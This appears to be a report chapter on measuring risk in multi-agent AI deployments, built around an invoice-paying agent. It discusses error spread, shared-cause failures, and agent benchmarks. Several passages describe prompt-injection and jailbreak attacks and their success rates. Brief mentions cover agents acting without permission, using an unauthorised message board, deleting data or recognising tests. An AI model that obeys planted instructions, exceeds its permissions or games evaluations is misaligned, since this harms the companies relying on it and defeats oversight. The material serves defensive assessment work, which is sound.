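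An average of five can also be misleading. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual choice for counts of independent events), about 45% of first failures cause no others, and the standard deviation of the total is 10, twice the average. A company that has seen only a handful of incidents could easily conclude that failures don't spread.

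*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) breaks R into parts that a designer can change. In the paper's simplest case, R is the number of links per agent, multiplied by the average exposure through each link and by the share of exposed agents that adopt the error. More links raise R but also let agents compare answers, so a designer may have to balance these two effects.

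Their example has 32 agents, each right 65% of the time, that settle questions by majority vote. An agent needs 16 links for the vote to be right at least 90% of the time. With an exposure of 0.12 per link, and with a third of exposed agents adopting the error, R is

16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64.

R stays below 1 up to 24 links, so the designer can choose any number of links from 16 to 24. If two thirds of exposed agents adopt the error, R is already 1.28 at 16 links, and no network of this kind can be both accurate enough and safe. The result assumes that every extra link adds exposure. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its recipients, more links don't raise R. The voting calculation also assumes that the agents' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when they run on the same model.

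Niu and colleagues also ran an experiment with six copies of the model grok-4.3. They planted a false claim in one agent and varied the number of links per agent.

| Links per agent | Immediate further adoptions (36 tasks) | Share of the other five agents ever adopting it (12 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33% |

Immediate adoptions rose in exact proportion to the number of links because a third of exposed agents adopted the claim in every network. This was largely a result of the design, since the prompts gave a reliability figure for each source and the model followed the more reliable source in all 420 decisions. The experiment therefore does not show how easily agents are misled in ordinary use.

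The branching formula assumes an endless supply of agents that have not yet encountered the error, which is roughly true of a large marketplace on the first day but not of the manufacturer's three agents. In the experiment, R was above 1 with five links, but the claim reached only 1.67 of the other agents on average and then stopped because every agent had already heard it. With two links, the formula predicts two further adoptions, and the experiment produced one.

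In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a single error in teams of agents that talked for several rounds. By the end, between 82% and 100% of agents had adopted it, depending on how the team was arranged. They fitted a model in which an error spreads if the chance of adoption per message, multiplied by a measure of how connected the network is, exceeds the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round. In the decentralised team, the chance of adoption was 0.37 and the chance of dropping the error was 0.025. At those rates, the error would spread even in a ring where each agent listens to just one other, because adoption is about 15 times as likely as dropping it.

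Two features of this model could mislead an assessor. In a strictly one-way chain, with no route back to an earlier agent, the connectivity measure is zero. The test would therefore report no growth even if the error passed through every agent. The model also treats each message as an independent attempt to persuade. If three agents repeat a claim to a fourth, the chance of adoption is

1 − (1 − 0.37)³ ≈ 0.75.

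But if the three use nearly the same words, an agent that rejects the first message will probably reject the others too, and the true figure could be close to 0.37. However, language models tend to go along with an apparent consensus, which could raise the figure above 0.75.

Differences between the tasks may explain why Xie and colleagues found that an error persisted while Jamshidi and colleagues found improvement along their chains of agents. Xie and colleagues tracked a single planted claim through repeated discussion, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the claims in an answer that each agent was supposed to improve. Xie and colleagues also tested software that traced where each claim had come from and intervened when necessary. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

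### Checks that fail together

Companies often respond to the risk of failures spreading by adding another check. Suppose two checks each miss 1% of errors. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.01% of errors. Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses come from a cause that makes both fail, such as a false entry in a register they both consult. The shared cause lets through 0.1% of errors, and independent misses add 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, or about eleven times the independent figure.

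| Errors that get past every check, per million | All misses independent | A tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Two checks | 100 | 1,081 |
| Three checks | 1 | 1,001 |

A third check adds almost no protection in the right-hand column, because the shared cause makes it fail too. Finding that cause would help the company more than adding the check.

Reliability engineers have used this calculation for decades, but it requires an estimate of the shared fraction, and nobody has a general figure for AI agents. A company can estimate its own by planting errors and recording which checks miss each one. It has to plant many, because two checks will rarely miss the same error. Among 3,000 planted errors, it should expect about three that both checks miss if a tenth of misses share a cause, and most likely none if the misses are independent. The calculation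 also treats a cause as either fully shared or not shared at all, but two language models may have many weaknesses that only partly overlap.

An experiment by Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, gives some idea of how much a shared source matters. They tested six arrangements of agents, built on three Qwen models of different sizes, on questions that required facts from several documents. They inserted a factual error either into the input that all the agents shared or into one agent's input. Averaged over the six arrangements, the shared error reduced accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the single-agent error reduced it by about 2 to 4. In one arrangement, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8%. Part of the difference is that more agents received the shared error, but shared inputs also spread errors to many agents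 in real systems. This gives the manufacturer a reason to protect the supplier register before adding a second agent to review payments.

Using different models protects only against faults in the models. The agents in AI Village came from several companies, but they all believed in the contact list because they trusted the same file.

### Building system risk from component risks

Real systems mix chains, branches and shared causes, so no single formula fits them. In a compositional assessment, the assessor measures how each component responds to a failure and combines the results into an estimate for the whole system. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) describe such a method in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* and apply it to a research assistant made by NVIDIA, where several of them work.

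The method represents the system as a graph, whose nodes are the parts that process information, such as models, tools and memory, and whose edges are what passes between them. The tester inserts an attack at a chosen edge with an "injection probe", and "evaluation probes" at later nodes score its effect from 0 (none) to 1 (complete success). For example, the tester can place a malicious passage directly among the search results, without writing a web page for the search tool to retrieve. The tester can therefore measure what an attack does inside the system separately from whether it can get in, which an ordinary test mixes together.

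The research assistant summarises its sources, refines the summary and then writes a final report. Ghosh and colleagues tested 22 scenarios with 21 attacks each and ran every attack five times, for a total of 2,310 runs. They scored each run at all three stages, which gave 6,930 scores.

Attacks hidden in outside data became weaker along the way, with an average score of 0.38 at the first stage and 0.17 at the last. The paper describes the two later stages as reducing the risk by 68% and 65%, but reductions that large would have left a score of only 0.04. The numbers fit if 68% of the risk remained after the second stage and 65% of that after the third:

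0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65 ≈ 0.17.

Harmful requests from users themselves scored 0.42 at first and 0.44 at the end, which suggests that the later stages gave no protection against them. Ghosh and colleagues call this amplification, but a change of 0.02 is weak evidence for that, especially as the language model that graded many of the outputs agreed exactly with human graders on only 77% of a sample. One scenario tested a self-spreading attack, in which the assistant was told to copy the attacker's instructions from stage to stage. None of its 105 runs succeeded.

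A company can't use 0.17 directly as a probability of harm, because it is an average score that includes partial successes. It also applies only after an attack has got in, so the company needs to know how often attacks get in. The research assistant is an easy case because it follows fixed steps and has read-only tools, whereas the invoice agent can send money and its next step depends on what the last one returned.

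Multiplying component results is safe only if the assessor measures each component in the state that the earlier ones leave behind. Suppose that fraudsters send the supplier-records agent 20 emails a month asking it to change a supplier's bank details, and that it accepts 5% of them. This puts one false account number in the register each month. In separate tests, the invoice agent's account check misses one false number in ten. Multiplying these figures gives

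20 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 wrong payments a month,

or roughly one a year. But once a false number is in the register, the account check misses it every time. If each successful fraudster sends one invoice, the company makes one wrong payment a month, ten times the estimate. Both component tests were accurate. The mistake was to treat the second result as independent of the first.

Yu and colleagues extend composition to predict the result for the whole system. They measure how much an error in each agent's input changes its output, then combine these measurements along the paths that messages take. In new cases, their predicted ranking of test conditions from least to most affected had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that related the original error directly to the final output. When they disabled one agent, their method identified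 the right agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% when they looked for the largest local change.

The predicted sizes were less reliable than the predicted order. Across ten subject areas, the average error ranged from 0.02, which is excellent, to 0.49, which is nearly useless, so the method is better for deciding which agent to fix first than for calculating an expected loss. It needs about 100 measurements for each agent, which is feasible for a company with three agents, but only if the company can run all of them.

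### Agents from different organisations

The manufacturer cannot run or even inspect its suppliers' billing agents. Reid and colleagues organise their report for Australia's industry department around this problem. They distinguish three tiers according to the rules that any two agents share.

| Tier | Common rules | Example for the invoice agent | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | The manufacturer's own three agents | The manufacturer |
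| Federated governance | Several organisations accept shared rules | Billing agents of suppliers that have signed an agreement on electronic invoices | Each company for its own agents; the parties or a platform for what passes between them |
| Open environment | None that anyone can rely on | An unknown supplier's agent that sends an invoice by email | Each company at its own boundary; otherwise only voluntary standards |

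A company can easily put itself in the wrong tier. If a supplier quietly installs an agent to answer the manufacturer's messages, and the manufacturer assumes clerks are answering them, it has an outside agent in its system that it doesn't know about.

Agents that follow shared rules can still misunderstand each other. A supplier's agent may take "due date" to mean the day the money must arrive, while the invoice agent takes it to mean the day the money must leave. A standard form with a due date field would not expose the difference, so Reid and colleagues recommend that the parties also agree on what key terms mean. Mistakes between companies are also harder to undo. The manufacturer can correct its own records at any time, but it needs the other company's cooperation or a dispute procedure to recover a payment. Each company also keeps its own logs, and nobody can join them to trace an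 error to its source unless the parties have agreed on common identifiers.

Reid and colleagues advise a company whose agent operates in an open environment to assume that any outside agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems. The company can then restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions, or rely on emerging standards by which agents prove who they represent. Restricting the agent is possible now, but makes it much less useful.

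Their report offers no probabilities and does not claim to list every risk. It is more useful for finding terms missing from an estimate and identifying who could supply them. Most of the problem may still lie ahead. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, so there is little experience of failures between organisations from which to calculate a rate.

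### Whether anyone can see the whole network

All these methods need a description of the network, and no single organisation has one. The manufacturer does not know which models its suppliers' agents use, which other agents they consult, or whether its bank depends on the same cloud provider as its largest supplier. A critic could fairly call any figure for the risk of the whole network a guess. The four replies to this objection don't all address the same part of it.

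Dependency maps are the most direct way to estimate how failures spread. Each company lists the models, suppliers and data flows that its agents rely on, and asks its partners to do the same. Even a partial map can reveal a common cause of failure, such as the invoice agent and the three largest billing agents all running on one developer's model, though it can't rule out others. Suppliers may refuse to disclose their models unless a contract requires it, and a map drawn from design documents leaves out connections that nobody designed, such as the unauthorised message board that agents used in the 2026 Hugging Face break-in.

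Limits on authority work without knowledge of the network. If the manufacturer's ordinary payments average €2,000, the invoice agent pays out about €950,000 on a normal working day. The company could ask its bank to stop all automated payments after €1.2 million in a day. The overnight fault that would have sent €20 million to a stranger could then cost at most €1.2 million, whatever caused it and however many agents were involved. The bank has to enforce the limit, because an agent or a faulty scaffold might bypass a limit set inside the company. Legitimate payments may also reach the limit on a busy day at the end of the quarter, so somebody has to be available to lift it.

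Staged tests provide evidence about how failures spread, whereas limits only contain the spread. Reid and colleagues suggest starting with a few agents in a closed environment and gradually adding more agents and permissions, while testers deliberately corrupt messages, delay replies and disconnect agents. The manufacturer could replace its suppliers' agents with simulated ones and make 1% of their messages wrong, then 5%, then 20%. Dividing the total number of failures by the number of planted errors gives the multiplier that the branching formula is meant to predict, and the company can see whether it rises as errors become more common. However, the company has to invent the simulated agents, so they will probably behave more like its own agents than the suppliers' real ones do. Joint tests with suppliers would be more realistic, but a manufacturer with hundreds of suppliers could arrange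 them with only a few.

Sector-wide monitoring addresses what the other three leave out. If 100 manufacturers each send one payment to the same fraudulent account, each sees a single error, but a bank or payment network could see all 100 and pause payments to the account before more companies lose money. Reid and colleagues propose this kind of monitoring for agents that share a platform, together with automatic pauses like those on stock exchanges. Companies may be reluctant to share commercial data with competitors, but this problem may be solvable. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the interbank messaging network, 13 banks jointly improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. An open environment, however, may have no operator to do the monitoring.

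The objection is therefore right about totals for a whole network, but a company can still cap its own losses. The cap protects only that company. A manufacturer that limits its payments to €1.2 million a day may still be passing false bank details to its suppliers' agents, and it has almost no way to estimate what those agents will do with them.

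## What agent benchmarks measure and how

The calculations for chains, branches and shared causes need numbers, such as how often a step succeeds or a check misses an error. For an agent not yet in service, most of these numbers come from benchmarks. A benchmark result is a success or failure rate on particular tasks in an artificial environment, so an assessor has to know what the tasks were and what counted as failure before using the result.

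### The parts of a benchmark

Every agent benchmark has an environment, tools, tasks and a scorer. The environment imitates the systems the agent would work with, such as a shop's order database, and the tools let the agent read or change it. A task is a job for the agent to do in that environment, and the scorer checks afterwards whether the agent succeeded. Security benchmarks also include an attack, usually text that the designers have planted where the agent will read it.

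The simplest scorer compares the final state of the environment with the correct one, for example by checking that the payment records contain exactly one new transfer, of €1,860 to supplier 4417. Another kind checks the agent's actions against a rule, such as a ban on writing to anyone outside the company. Neither can detect whether a message to a supplier was misleading, so designers usually use a second language model to judge such questions, although its judgments are sometimes wrong.

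*τ-bench*, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), tests customer-service agents for an online shop and an airline. The shop has 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and a written policy. Its agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database.

A language model plays the customer, Mei Davis. Under its instructions, she wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest version of each. If she can do only the return or only the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear how much each would save. The agent can't see these instructions and knows only what Mei tells it.

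The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so Mei has to choose. The agent finds her order, looks up cheaper beds and chairs, and tells her that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. She chooses the return, and the agent runs the return tool with the order number, the item number and her credit card. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, the scorer checks that the return is the only change to the database and that the agent's messages contain both amounts. Each check gives 1 or 0, and the score is their product:

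score = database check × message check.

An agent that returns the bottle without mentioning $41.64 therefore scores 0. But an agent that returns it without asking Mei for the confirmation the policy requires can score 1, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because the database looks the same either way. The invoice agent could pass a similar test if it paid without checking the delivery and the goods happened to have arrived.

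A final-state check would be better at catching the split invoices, because the correct final state has one payment of €14,400 waiting for the clerk, not three completed payments of €4,800. The designers would only have to think to include a large invoice and a supplier willing to split it.

This kind of scoring is fair only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with an older model, then checked the tasks with few or no successes for ambiguous instructions. Many office jobs have several acceptable outcomes, so a benchmark built this way has to leave them out.

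### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over *k* attempts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

chance of success every time = *p*ᵏ.

At *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, the agent is almost certain to succeed at least once but has only a 43% chance of succeeding all eight times.

Researchers who test programming models often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. This measure suits programming because a programmer can generate eight versions of a program, test them all and keep one that works. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work where every attempt must be right. The invoice agent cannot pay a supplier eight times and keep the correct payment, so a company needs pass^k to judge whether the agent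 is reliable.

For attacks, *p* is the attacker's success rate per attempt. The company needs to know the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, because a fraudster who fails 24 times can still profit from the 25th. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 40% over 25 attempts and 87% over 100. A benchmark can supply *p*, but *k* depends on the deployment. The manufacturer can keep *k* low by blocking a sender after the first suspicious invoice, although a fraudster can open new accounts.

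Both formulas apply to a single task. They can be badly misleading when *p* is an average over many tasks, because failures cluster on some of them, as they did on the smudged scans. The published results below show how large the effect can be. The first row comes from Yao and colleagues, and the others come from *𝜏-knowledge*, a newer benchmark from Sierra, the company that builds customer-service agents and created τ-bench.

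| Model and tasks | Success on one attempt | *p*ᵏ, if all tasks were equally hard | Measured success every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shop, 8 attempts | 61% | 2% | about 25% |
| GPT-5.2, banking, 4 attempts | 25.5% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, banking, 4 attempts | 37.4% | 2.0% | 20.6% |

Measured reliability is at least about ten times the predicted value in every row, because each model completes some tasks reliably and others rarely. A company that knows in advance which tasks the agent completes reliably can assign it those and keep the rest for staff, but the score alone does not show which tasks they are.

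To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With nine successes in ten runs and *k* = 8, this gives 9/45, or 20%. Ten successes would have given 100%, so the estimate for any one task is very rough and only the average over many tasks is worth reporting.

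At 10,000 invoices a month, the invoice agent has practically no chance of a perfect month at any realistic error rate. The average success rate is more useful for predicting how many invoices will go wrong. Pass^k helps show whether the agent will keep making errors on the same kinds of invoice.

### Reliability on ordinary work

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes τ-bench as well suited to measuring reliability, partly because errors can accumulate over its long conversations. In 2024, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. A later version added 114 telecom tasks in which both the customer and the agent can use tools (*MUA-RL*, 2025). Leading models now routinely score above 80% on all three sets, so these tasks no longer separate good agents from very good ones.

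Sierra released a harder set, τ-Banking, in March 2026. The agent has to search 698 documents about a fictional bank's products and procedures. An average task requires nine or ten tool calls and information from about 19 documents. Some tools are missing from the agent's initial list, and it can learn about them only from the documents (*τ-Knowledge*, 2026). The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, completed about a quarter of the tasks. Even when the testers gave models the right documents, the best result was only about 40%, so finding them was not the only difficulty. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% while doing its own searching. OpenAI has since released its more capable GPT-6 models, so current agents can probably do better.

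Sierra also reports that many models carried out the right actions and then took others without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside an order for a replacement card. An agent that does this scores 0, the same as an agent that does nothing. A bank would much prefer the agent that does nothing, so a risk assessor needs to see the failed runs as well as the score.

Telephone agents are less reliable than text agents. In Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, they completed 26% to 38% of tasks under realistic noise and interruptions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before replying. The most common obstacle was checking the caller's identity, since an agent that mishears one letter of an email address can't complete the rest of the task.

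METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relates reliability to the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. The length is the time that a human expert needs, and the tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can take the form

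P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on two-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about five minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a company can leave an agent alone for eight hours.

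Agents have improved faster than METR could write tasks for them. In the January version of its task set (METR, 2026), only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. By May, METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer results, which include much longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

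The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an eight-hour horizon could really be three and a half hours or eighteen. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

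For the invoice agent, the horizon is almost irrelevant, because a clerk needs only a few minutes for an invoice. It matters more when a company plans to give an agent a long project, or wants to know how much an agent could accomplish if it acted against instructions. Success on METR's tasks doesn't guarantee success in a job, either. Epoch AI, a research group, tried six models on its own staff's work, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

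### Compliance with harmful requests

Some benchmarks test whether agents refuse harmful requests, because a reliable agent is also useful to criminals. *AgentHarm* (2024) gives agents openly malicious tasks that take several steps, in categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. The agents use imitations of real tools, so testers can let them continue without hurting anyone. *AgentHarm* keeps 30% of its tasks private, because a model might refuse a task only because it appeared in its training data.

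AgentHarm scores both whether an agent refuses a harmful task and how well it carries the task out. Suppose a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its refusals, cuts refusals from 90% to 10% but confuses the model so badly that it completes almost nothing. The agent would seem very dangerous if judged by refusals alone, but AgentHarm would show that it had become mostly useless for both harmful and legitimate tasks.

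Researchers still use AgentHarm. *StepGuard* (2026), a method for checking an agent's actions one at a time, uses it. But AgentHarm's requests are explicit, and the manufacturer should worry about harmful requests that look routine. For example, a dishonest clerk could ask the invoice agent to pay a "consultant" who is the clerk's cousin. An agent could refuse every AgentHarm task and still pay the cousin, because nothing in the request looks wrong.

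### Resistance to prompt injection

Most tests of prompt injection start from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark by researchers at ETH Zurich. It began with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security test cases in four environments that imitate an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. Each test case pairs a user's task with an injection task, which is what the attacker wants the agent to do. For example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill, while a planted instruction tells it to send money elsewhere. The scorer uses the final state of the environment and the record of tool calls to determine whether the attack succeeded (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 2026).

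AgentDojo reports three figures: how often the agent completes the user's task without an attack, how often it completes that task under attack, and how often the attacker's task succeeds. The last two can add up to more than 100%, as *SecOPD* (2026) points out, because an agent can complete both tasks in the same run. Those runs are especially dangerous because the user gets the expected result and has no reason to look further.

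By version 1.2.1, the benchmark had 949 pairs, 560 of them in the workspace and 144 in the bank, so a pooled score depends mostly on the workspace. If attacks on a model succeeded 20% of the time in the bank and 2% everywhere else, the pooled rate would be 4.7%. The manufacturer should look at the banking figure, because its agent moves money.

#### The US government's hijacking tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used AgentDojo to study how much such scores depend on the attacker. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to these attacks. The strongest attack already in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time.

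CAISI then worked with specialists from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks against this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target company. CAISI does not state how many tasks it held back, so the margin of error on the 81% is unclear, but sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

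Both tests used the same model. The 11% came from testing it against attacks that its developer could have known about, and the 81% from attacks by people who had studied it. A company that pays out €19 million a month should plan for attackers who have studied the model it uses.

CAISI looked more closely at five injection tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When testers tried each attack 25 times, the average rate of succeeding at least once was 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded, so some attacks must have failed on all 25. An average of 80% could come, for example, from four tasks at 100% and one at 0%.

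That average hides how often each injection task succeeds, which matters most for estimating risk. Suppose attacks make one model send the harmless email 90% of the time and steal files 10% of the time, while a second model's rates are reversed. Both average 50%, but the second model is more dangerous. An assessor should combine each injection task's success rate with its severity, as for any other scenario.

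#### Newer tests of injection

Researchers have since made the tasks more realistic. In AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, the agent needs to follow some of the instructions it finds in outside material, so it can't succeed by ignoring all of them. The benchmark has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases involving shopping, daily life and the software platform GitHub. *AutoDojo* (2026), which builds on both benchmarks, sorts the 60 tasks by how much the user leaves open. Only 18 are fully specified. The invoice agent routinely has the same difficulty, because "pay this invoice" means taking the amount from a document that a stranger may have written.

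AgentDyn also shows why testers need to report usefulness as well as security. Li and colleagues tested CaMeL, a strict defence that relies on policies written for each environment. No attack succeeded against it with any model they tried, so it would get a perfect score on attack rate alone. But the agents did not complete any of the users' tasks, with or without an attack.

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people developed their own attacks on agents. Dziemian (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. That result is less alarming than it sounds because each model faced about 21,000 attacks if they were divided evenly, and even a success rate of one in 10,000 would then have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. The differences between models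 are more informative. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and that more capable models were not always more resistant.

CAISI also found that attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Some families of attack worked across many models and situations. If a company uses a second model to check the first, one attack may therefore get past both.

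According to *AutoPI* (2026), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all now use a benchmark from this competition in their own reports, and Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of the competition's attacks. A fixed set makes models easy to compare, but the resulting attack success rate is closer in kind to CAISI's 11% than to its 81%.

### Harm without an attacker

The invoice agent's double payments and split invoices did not require a malicious user or an injected instruction. Benchmarks for this kind of harm are newer, and many test computer-use agents, which work through a screen and browser. OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself.

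*OSGuard* (2026) focuses on ordinary requests, with no malicious instruction and no openly hostile environment. Whether an action is safe depends on what the agent finds when it starts work. Suppose an employee asks for more disk space, and the largest folder contains the only copy of last year's invoices. Deleting the folder would earn full marks on a benchmark that measured only task completion.

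OSGuard evaluates both the agent's individual actions and their results, which can differ. For example, an agent might try to delete a folder and fail because it lacks permission. The files remain intact, but only because of the permission setting. Checking the result is often straightforward, because software can test whether the files still exist. Deciding what should count as harm is harder, because the scorer can include only the kinds of damage its designers foresaw, and the main reason to run such a test is to find damage they didn't foresee.

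### Several agents, and risks without a benchmark

Tests of how agents affect one another mostly measure wrong answers. ErrPropBench-10, which Yu and colleagues built for their experiments on shared errors, covers ten settings that test knowledge and reasoning. Jamshidi and colleagues extended their chains of agents from three to five and seven. They followed false claims from one agent to the next and recorded whether each agent corrected, preserved, weakened or amplified them. A company could use the same four categories to follow a false account number through its own agents.

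Neither of these captures cascading impact, the total harm after one failure has caused others, and no usable public benchmark does so yet. Cascading impact depends on much more than how many agents believe an error. If a company makes 100 wrong payments, it loses €1,000 if they average €10 and €500,000 if they average €5,000. A benchmark that counts wrong answers would score the two cases alike. It would also leave out the later harm when an unpaid supplier stops deliveries and a production line runs out of parts.

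A scorer that measured the harm in euros would need a model of how those suppliers, banks and factories respond, so its results would depend heavily on the designers' assumptions. If the simulated bank stopped suspicious payments after ten minutes, an agent paying every six seconds could make 100 of them. If the bank took five hours, the same agent could make 3,000 without behaving any differently.

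Benchmarks also leave out slow changes in memory, because they usually start each task from a prepared state to make results repeatable. That state excludes accumulated notes like those that caused the invoice agent's trouble in June. The table matches some of the invoice agent's possible failures with the nearest benchmark.

| Failure | Nearest benchmark | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads €1.250,00 | τ-bench and τ-Banking | The company's own invoices and number formats |
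| A dishonest clerk has it pay a cousin | AgentHarm | Requests that look innocent |
| A hidden instruction makes it leak prices | AgentDojo, AgentDyn | Attackers who have studied this agent |
| It deletes the only copy of some invoices | OSGuard | Kinds of damage that nobody foresaw |
| A false account number passes from one agent to another | ErrPropBench-10 | Payments, and the checks between agents |
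| It follows an outdated note in June | None of these | Months of accumulated memory |
| Unpaid suppliers stop deliveries and halt production | None | Other organisations, and the total loss |

For the risks in the last two rows, the manufacturer has to rely on its own staged tests and on limits such as the bank's daily cap. Under NIST's Measure function, it should also record both as risks it cannot measure, so that nobody later mistakes a missing score for a low one.

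## How far benchmark results support a claim about risk

Suppose the manufacturer's IT department runs the invoice agent on 300 test invoices, finds no wrong payments and tells the finance director that the risk of using it is low. That conclusion depends on five assumptions, which the department probably hasn't written down.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| A pass means that the agent did the work properly | The scorer accepts wrong work, or the task has a shortcut |
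| The agent in service is the same as the agent in the test | The scaffold differs, or a safeguard isn't running |
| The agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it | It recognises the test |
| There were enough trials | The failures are too rare to appear in 300 invoices |
| The remaining failures cost little | One rare failure costs more than all the ordinary ones |

### Faulty tasks and scorers

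Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, assessed the task validity, outcome validity and reporting of ten popular agent benchmarks. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scorer passes an agent if and only if it has completed the task. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

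One of the ten was τ-bench. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to change, and the agent should refuse and leave the booking unchanged. A program that returned empty responses also passed these tasks, because it changed nothing. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent built on GPT-4o. A test set for the invoice agent would have the same weakness if it contained many invoices that nobody should pay. The manufacturer could check for this in an hour by testing a program that does nothing.

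Other benchmarks had errors of very different sizes:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | An agent can pass without doing the work | A possible score of 100% with no task completed |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on software) | Several, which the researchers corrected | Scores 33 percentage points too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Automatic tests miss some errors | Scores 31 percentage points too high |
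| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Faulty matching of text | Scores 5.2% too high |
| SWE-bench-Verified (repairing software) | Tests of the repaired program miss some errors | Agents can pass 5.2% of tasks with a wrong repair |

Small errors still matter when the leading agents have similar scores. On SWE-bench-Verified, 24% of the top 50 places in the ranking were wrong. Scores can also be too low. WebArena's websites limited how often an agent could use them, which stopped some agents from finishing their tasks. This kind of error would matter more in a test of hacking ability than in a test of office work, because it could make a dangerous agent look harmless.

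Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Many of its checks are simple, such as clearing out leftover data between tasks and keeping the correct answers where the agent can't reach them. KernelBench left its answers in the graphics chip's memory. The checklist also recommends investigating odd results from trial runs. If agents fail easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard ones, they may have found a shortcut. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes a benchmark for research agents whose designers found and closed shortcuts during a pilot study. They also gave the scoring to a separate agent so that the agent under test could not score itself.

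### The agent in the test and the agent in service

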